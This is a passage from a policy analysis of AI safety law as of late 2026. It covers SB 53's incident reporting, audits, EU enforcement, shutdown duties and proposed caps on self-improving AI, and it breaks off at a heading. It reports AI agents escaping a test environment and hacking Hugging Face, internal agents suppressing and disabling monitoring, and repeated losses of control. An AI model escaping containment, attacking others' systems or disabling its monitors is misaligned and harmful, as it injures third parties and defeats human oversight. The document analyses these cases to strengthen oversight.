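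The penalty weighs more on a company just at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which would take about 18 hours to earn $1 million. The penalty could also grow depending on how courts count violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a report that is 90 days late counts as one violation or 90, so the maximum could be $1 million or $90 million. New York City's hiring law counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, although its fines are at most $1,500 each.

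### Lawsuits and reputation

AI companies can also be sued under laws other than SB 53. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

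OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta is asking for money and a court order to stop the risky testing. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million if it delayed a new model by even a few days.

The case also shows how published promises can matter outside SB 53. When a company describes its precautions in detail, prosecutors and customers can compare that description with its conduct, and misleading statements to customers were already illegal before SB 53. But the legal risk may lead the company to promise less.

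California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, he accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even the official with the most power to verify a company's claims has struggled to do so.

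Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and three other groups are seeking court orders under the same unfair competition law as Bonta. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A month earlier, eight other states had filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Courts may take years to decide such cases, and a suit over harm to teenagers gives a company little reason to test for biological risks.

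Reputational pressure can work faster. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company facing public anger has an interest in looking cooperative, so the request may not reflect a change in how OpenAI tests models. This pressure also depends on outsiders finding out what happened. OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which was able to speak up, but when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, there may be no victim to tell anyone.

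## Incident reports, outside audits and the bodies that enforce them

When a company writes its own safety plan and tests its own models, outsiders usually learn of a failure only if the company reports it, an employee speaks up or an auditor finds it. California's SB 53 requires companies to report some failures and protects some employees who might reveal other failures. Illinois has added outside audits. In Europe, officials can inspect a model themselves and fine the company that made it.

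### What California makes companies report

A frontier developer must report every *critical safety incident* involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In SB 53, the California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gets into a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
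- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office has to review only those reports that come from developers.

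Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss. The other clauses require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. By 1929, American aviation officials were already tabulating minor accidents as well as fatal ones.

The 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that watches its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it identifies incidents, but the company decides how closely to monitor its models.

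Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The Office might then learn of a weakness before it causes an accident, but only if the developer has found it.

The public will see very little of this, because incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but these reports can include only anonymised, combined information.

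### The attack on Hugging Face

The first hard case under SB 53 arose less than seven months after the law took effect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pho reported that the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

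The attack doesn't meet the definition of two of the four kinds of incident, because they require "death or bodily injury" and it hurt nobody. It doesn't fit the clause on catastrophic risk either, because the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. The agents were being tested, but the clause exempts only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. Even so, the state would have had to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not merely escaped, and that this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law doesn't explain how large an increase is "material".

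A later disclosure seems to fit that clause better. According to Boone's description of the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened during actual use rather than in a test. If OpenAI sent the Office a report about those agents, the public has no right to see it, so other companies can't use it to learn how the state interprets the clause.

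Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original draft. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. One example in the bill was a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Because this wording doesn't require an injury, it would have been more likely to cover the attack, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased.

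Newsom himself had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over the escapes, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

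A governor's order can't give an agency powers that the legislature has withheld. The only regulations that SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services write are ones that allow companies to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. The legislature would have to pass another bill to change the definition of an incident.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

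This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the monitoring duty would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. But the definition closely matches the last accident. It leaves out an agent that damages its own developer's systems, and one that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, so legislators can check a new definition against several cases.

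### An investigation under older laws

Attorney General Bonta could investigate OpenAI without SB 53. When he opened the inquiry, he said he was watching the industry's compliance with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from when he cleared its corporate restructuring the year before. Under it, OpenAI had to make security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

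California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation into the attack. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information before anyone has proved that it broke a law. Bonta says OpenAI's answers were thin, but his investigation still found that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He reports the admission in the complaint he filed in November.

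That figure is uncertain because it comes from one side of a lawsuit, and "lost control" could mean anything from a forbidden web search to a serious attack. But if none of the 80 cases met SB 53's definition, the Office's first yearly report could leave all of them out.

Under the older laws, Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). At that rate, he would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost it much more.

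OpenAI points out that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. A judge will have to decide whether its conduct before July was unfair, deceptive or a public nuisance. These terms are broad enough to cover a technology that nobody imagined when legislators wrote them, so they don't need updating. But a company can't tell from them in advance how secure a test environment has to be.

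Other officials have used general laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to answer questions under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, so it didn't require a state AI safety law.

### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate.

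This rule covers more situations than the duty to report incidents, because it also applies to dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. After an escape like the one in July, a safety researcher with good grounds could warn the Attorney General that the next one might cause $1 billion in damage, even if the company had nothing to report.

It covers few people, though. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety isn't covered, and a contractor probably isn't either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The list of people an employee may tell also omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects the incident reports.

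The Act does leave California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including to a government agency such as the Office. It would help the engineer if her company had skipped a test it had promised to run, but much less if she had seen a danger the company had no legal duty to prevent or report.

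Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its directors every quarter and update the employee every month on its investigation, so the employee can at least find out whether it is doing anything.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, calls the $10,000 penalty for each retaliation violation "meagre". A lawsuit by the employee may worry a company more. Once she shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees and to stop retaliating while the case continues.

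LawAI also points out that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law. Better protection for employees would not solve this problem. An employee could take a real risk to warn officials about a lawful danger, and those officials, like the American radio inspectors of 1926, could do little about it.

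### Outside audits

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, as ARI complains, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the law gives public bodies the means to verify what companies report. But they also conclude that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

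An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. A law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires a yearly audit.

An auditor with access to internal records could probably have settled in an afternoon whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing from the company's system cards.

An audit is only as demanding as the standard it uses. If an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised to ask its model twenty questions about viruses will pass by asking them. To find out whether the model is dangerous, auditors would need a test that the company didn't choose, like the pressure test for steamboat boilers. Nobody has an equally clear pass mark for an AI model, but auditors could at least repeat some of a company's tests to see whether they get similar results.

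A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A state could avoid this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself, as Congress did with steamboat inspectors in 1852.

A yearly audit will also often come late. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart, so a yearly auditor might review the tests for both models long after customers had started using them. The audit could still reveal a bad habit, such as cutting tests short before a launch, in time to correct it for the next model.

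Good auditors may be hard to find. Three people who worked on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have since taken new jobs. Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, joined OpenAI. The state has gained an expert, but the companies compete for the same few people and can pay much more. Federal judges had similar trouble finding steamboat inspectors after 1838.

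In 2026 California passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws. Recognising auditors is useful, but it doesn't oblige developers to hire them.

A third California law from that year, SB 1119, requires independent audits of how safe companion chatbots are for children, but SB 53 does not require them for catastrophic risks.

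### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

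The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would risk $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers. California's Attorney General would have to go to court to get the same result.

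Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Office. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and it does not require $1 billion in damage. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. It is less clear how these duties apply to an attack by an experimental model that its developer has never offered to European customers.

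The Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it isn't yet clear how it will treat a company that resists. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Office will also need staff who can evaluate a model as well as the company's own engineers, or it won't learn much from its right of access.

The Union has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

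That argument is reasonable because a duty without a standard can produce meaningless certificates, as the steamboat law of 1838 did. But waiting for a standard gives companies that dislike the duty a reason to let the standard take longer. The postponement didn't suspend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risks.

### Federal attempts to override the states

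Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Federal law could therefore remove the duties that states impose, even if no state legislature voted to repeal them.

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The California Attorney General wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, arguing that such a fast-moving technology needed the flexibility states could offer. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

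The Trump administration then looked for ways around Congress. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the successor to the Radio Commission, asked whether it had the authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is invalid.

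By the autumn of 2026 the administration was promoting self-regulation. According to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington at the end of September and endorsed that approach. Companies then began working to adopt the safety framework Trump had laid out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, so federal policy was not entirely hands-off.

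SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when California officials were proposing to strengthen the state's rules. But a company that expects Congress to pre-empt the law still has less reason to spend money on complying.

A single national law could be better than several state ones, as it was for aviation after 1926, but that depends on what Congress puts in it. ARI worries that Congress might copy SB 53 and bar the states from going further. The definition that did not cover the Hugging Face attack would then apply nationwide, and California could no longer correct it.

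### How the duties rank

The table puts the five questions to each duty, with the one most likely to change a company's conduct at the top.

| Duty | Covers the cause of harm? | Can a breach be seen? | Can an official act? | Does obeying it reduce harm? | Can it be revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules and inspection powers | Largely | Yes, if officials use their right of access | Yes, with large fines or withdrawal of the model | Probably | Partly, by the Commission |
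| Yearly audits in Illinois | Only as far as the auditor's standard does | Yes, from internal records | Depends on what the state does about a bad audit | If the standard is demanding | Auditors can improve their methods |
| SB 53 whistleblower rules | Cover dangers as well as harm, but protect few people | Usually, by the employee who suffers retaliation | A court can, for the employee | Only if someone acts on the warning | By the legislature |
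| SB 53 incident reports | Miss most near misses | Rarely, because the company decides what qualifies | Yes, with a fine of up to $1 million for large developers | Little so far | By the legislature |

Europe ranks first because officials there can act without waiting for a report from a company, an employee or a victim. But if the Commission never uses its power to evaluate a model that the developer would rather not open to inspection, its rules will become symbolic and should rank last.

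Audits and whistleblower rules are harder to rank against each other. An auditor comes every year whether or not anyone dares to complain, but usually sees what the company has written down. An employee may know that those records are false. If Illinois lets developers choose lenient auditors, California's whistleblower rules could easily be more useful than the audits.

Incident reporting comes last because of how the law defines an incident, which would be fairly easy to change. The legislature could require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model outside its test environment, even if nobody gets hurt. The Office of Emergency Services might then receive dozens of reports a year from one company, most of them trivial. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort such information. The state could ask for a few lines about every escape and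 a full account only when an agent got into someone else's systems or disabled its own monitoring.

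## Shutdown duties and limits on the speed of AI development

SB 53 doesn't stop developers from training any model. Legislators are now considering much stronger rules that would let officials shut down a model or slow the research that leads to the next one. Strong rules can be hard to enforce. Britain set a speed limit for traction engines in 1861, before constables had an instrument for measuring speed. AI research is even harder to observe because it takes place inside companies' data centres.

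### What "full shutdown" meant in SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a shutdown duty. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly.

Legislators changed which copies the shutdown requirement covered. The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and everything derived from it, on all computers, including rented ones, controlled by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. An earlier wording had covered anyone's computers. The final bill added training still under way, but for finished models it covered only the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large clusters needed their own way to cut off a customer's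 model.

A developer that kept its model's weights private could therefore have complied by stopping its own servers. The duty mostly covered copies under the developer's control, which were the easiest to stop. If the developer had published the weights, or someone had stolen them, other people could have run copies on machines it couldn't reach.

Developers would have shown compliance mainly through documents. Each would have had to describe in a safety protocol when it would shut a model down, and a senior officer would have had to certify the company's compliance every year. The June draft required officers to certify under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that penalty in August. The final bill also required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026.

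It did not define "promptly" or require a developer to practise a shutdown. An auditor could have read the plan and interviewed the engineers without learning whether they needed ten minutes or two days to find and stop every copy. A drill would have shown this, much as a pressure test showed whether a steamboat boiler would hold. The auditor could have picked a time, told the company to shut down one model and checked what was still running.

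Senator Wiener argued that the bill mostly required large companies to do safety testing they had already promised. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The shutdown duty particularly worried people who build on openly published models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that developers would hesitate to build on a program that someone might delete. Wiener replied that the duty did not apply once a model had left its developer's control. This largely answered Li's objection, but it also meant the law could do little about a dangerous model after its release.

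In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not object to the shutdown duty. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", which is the usual worry about symbolic laws. He also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### From a kill switch to a brake

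Two years later, in November 2026, Newsom's own administration recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). It also wanted the state to be able to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help design and build their own successors. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation.

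Newsom doubts that a single switch would work. In *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*, McCormick (2026) quotes him telling a San Francisco conference on 1 December that the industry had talked about a kill switch for years but "No one can find it." He proposed an "emergency brake" that could gradually slow a system down, and said he would order state agencies to prepare for the new laws before legislators passed them.

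Companies can turn off their own servers, and they do so when they retire an old model. Shutting down a model is harder when copies run elsewhere, or when hospitals and banks depend on it. Officials may also hesitate to order something as drastic as a shutdown, just as the EPA hesitated to list hazardous air pollutants when listing one might close factories. They would probably find it easier to order a company to slow its research by a tenth.

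A US House bill from July 2026 would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post from Bureau of AI, objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence while leaving open what evidence would justify it, who would order it, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. American officials had a wreck to examine when they grounded the Fokker F-10 in 1931, but an official who has to act before an AI catastrophe may have only some test scores and an engineer's concerns.

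If a company ignored an order to withdraw a public chatbot, its customers would know within minutes, but they wouldn't know if it withdrew the chatbot and kept using the same model for its own research.

### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes four main duties and powers:

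- A company could devote only a limited share of its computing power to recursive self-improvement.
- It would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- It would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could adjust both.

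The next day's report, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as powers the Office could use after a finding that AI was advancing dangerously fast. The Office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or require developers to use a set share of their computing power to reduce risks.

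If the cap applies from the start, a company breaks the law as soon as it exceeds it. If the Office must make a finding before the cap applies, the company can dispute the finding, and the cap may take effect only after the burst of progress it was supposed to slow.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. A ranking doesn't go out of date the way a fixed compute threshold does, but someone has to measure how fast each lab is moving, and the labs hold much of the evidence. The limits also wouldn't apply to the sixth-fastest lab until it overtook one of the top five.

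Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a separate bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his measures would require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators set up under an earlier law, probably the verification organisations in SB 813. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the package would create safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. These plans could have the same weakness as SB 1047 if nobody has to test them.

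Any self-improvement at all would breach a pause. That may make a pause simpler to enforce than a 25 per cent cap, but it also means a pause needs an even more precise definition. An engineer who asks an AI model to fix a bug in a training program, for example, is using AI to improve AI in a small way. Britain's ban on civil flying in August 1914 was also total, but people could see an aeroplane and they agreed on what flying was.

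Precision matters even more if the penalty is prison. Representative Ro Khanna is planning a federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would forbid companies to build AI that improves itself until the government has safeguards in place. The bill would also carry criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. In 1926 the Zenith radio company escaped conviction partly because the judge would not interpret an ambiguous criminal law broadly.

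Supporters of the California bills argue that companies are using AI to build new models faster than anyone can understand the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who leads a safety research firm, told Focal News that this cycle speeds up both the technology and its dangers. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of Becker's bill, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks.

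Opponents of such limits doubt the danger, the need for a law, or both. In September, Sacks said that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission.

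Events that month partly supported him. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models. However, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever a rival catches up, and a company that never made a pledge can keep training.

Another common argument is that limits in California would help China win the AI race. McCormick reports that Newsom dismissed it, saying that China understands regulation. But Chinese regulation would keep the race even only if it slowed the same kind of research.

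### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. On 30 November he followed it with a plan for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that evaluators work inside the labs with "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

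Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's *AI* (2026). If a lab finished a much stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave each model 106 days to help with research before the next one was finished. A 60-day wait would leave 60 days, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. Research would slow by less than these figures suggest, because older models would keep working during the wait.

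A wait of two or three months is useful mainly if someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait when the results are bad, because otherwise the company gets the same model later.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge fits the risk assessments and resident evaluators better than the waiting period. Assessments and evaluators could protect Anthropic from new competitors if the law also covered small developers, as Sacks complained the company's draft bill did. The waiting period would expose it to more competition, because it would slow the leading labs most. A lab in third place could keep using its existing models while Anthropic waited.

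Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

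Lifland and the opponents of regulation who cite China agree that a limit in one country can delay AI development only by as much as that country's lead over the next. They disagree about whether to respond with a treaty or with no limit.

### A 20 per cent report under a 25 per cent cap

Suppose the Office of Emergency Services set Becker's cap at 25 per cent, and a lab reported that 20 per cent of its computing power had gone to self-improvement in a 30-day month. The lab has 500,000 chips. If they all ran day and night, it had 360 million chip-hours to divide. An inspector with full access to the same records might divide them differently:

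| Use | Lab's count, in millions of chip-hours | Inspector's count, in millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 72 (20%) | 108 (30%) |
| Ordinary research | 108 (30%) | 72 (20%) |
| Safety work | 36 (10%) | 36 (10%) |
| Serving customers | 144 (40%) | 144 (40%) |

The lab and the inspector disagree about how to classify 36 million chip-hours of experiments that AI agents designed and human researchers approved. The lab calls them ordinary research because a person made the final decision. The inspector calls them self-improvement because an AI model designed them and the results were used to develop its successor. Neither has invented a number, but the lab exceeds the cap only if these experiments count as self-improvement.

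How well the cap covers the cause of harm therefore depends on what the law counts toward it. If the law counts only the computing that AI agents use to reason and write code, the share could be tiny, because an agent might need a few chips for an hour to design an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a week. If the law counts every experiment that an AI model helped with, the share could include nearly all research at a lab whose engineers use AI every day.

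An inspector could check the total fairly easily. A lab's scheduling software records which job ran on which chips, for how long and for which team. Invoices and electricity bills give a rough check on those records, and a cloud company that rents chips to the lab keeps its own records. To learn what a job was for, the inspector would also need the code, the research proposal and the logs of what the AI agents did.

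Becker's independent evaluators could see all this only if the law gave them access to the records behind the report. Bonta could subpoena the records, though he has had little success subpoenaing OpenAI. A lab employee could also warn officials, but SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on safety.

A lab could stay under the cap by classifying the work under other categories. It could book the training of a better coding model as product development, since customers will pay for the model, even though its own researchers will use it too. It could count teaching one model to find mistakes in another's work as safety research, which is a common kind of such research but can also help train a stronger model. If staff use the lab's AI agents through the same service as customers, their use could be counted as "serving customers".

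These categories are large enough to hide a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and other development work rather than the final training of models it released.

If an evaluator found a breach, officials would need either a much larger penalty than SB 53's or the power to make the lab stop the excess work.

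Even if the lab complied honestly, the cap might not slow it much. The cap is a percentage of the lab's total chip-hours, so it rises as the lab adds chips. If the lab bought 50 per cent more chips to serve more customers, its limit would rise from 90 million chip-hours a month to 135 million, and it could legally increase its self-improvement work from 72 million chip-hours to nearly double that. Better methods would also let it learn more from each chip-hour. The Office could lower the percentage at its next quarterly review, or legislators could set the cap in chip-hours from the start. Parliament took 27 years to replace Britain's 20 mph limit, so quarterly reviews would be a great improvement if the Office had the staff to do them.

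### What computing records can prove

Most research on how to check computing use concerns treaties, where each country expects the others to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, which could produce hard-to-forge records of their work. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these methods into a reliable system, but warn that no one has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the tools.

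Such tools could help check Becker's reports. They would make it much harder for a lab to leave a building full of chips out of its total. It would also be much harder to pass off a large training run as customer service, because chips communicate in different patterns when training a model than when answering questions. But records from the chip alone could not show whether a person or an AI agent designed an experiment, because the arithmetic can be exactly the same.

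In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) treat the two problems separately. They would enforce limits on the size of training runs by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. For dangerous research, they propose legal bans and a wider range of checks. A cap on self-improvement falls largely under dangerous research, although it is expressed in computing power.

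American officials don't yet have an agreed way to measure self-improvement either. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct a federal centre to track it. Representative Whitesides, one of the sponsors, presents the bill as a response to the July statement in which employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Measuring self-improvement first would give a later cap a firmer basis, but it would not slow development in the meantime.

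Amodei's resident evaluators could judge the purpose of an experiment better than any device, because they could read the proposal and ask the researchers about it. They would need to be free to report their findings without the company's approval. A proposed California ballot initiative would go further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would create a commission that could certify evaluators, audit companies and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of AI capabilities.

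The waiting period is probably the easiest of the proposed limits to check with the records that companies already keep. An evaluator would only have to find out when a model was finished and when it first did research work, rather than classify millions of chip-hours. A lab could still cheat by using an almost finished version and starting the waiting period later. The law could prevent this by starting the period when the model first reaches a set score on an agreed test and requiring the lab to run that test every week during training.

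## How far the history supports the warning

The case for worrying about the first AI safety rules is an argument from history. Written out, it has four premises:

1. First rules for new technologies are often symbolic.
2. Identifiable defects made them so.
3. Some AI requirements share those defects.
4. Nothing about AI cancels the effect.

If all four are true, those AI requirements will do little unless legislators repair them.

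The third premise has the most direct support. SB 53 lets a company choose the standards in its safety framework, and the law's definition of an incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The other three depend on how much we can generalise from old laws, and the first is the weakest.

### The laws people remember

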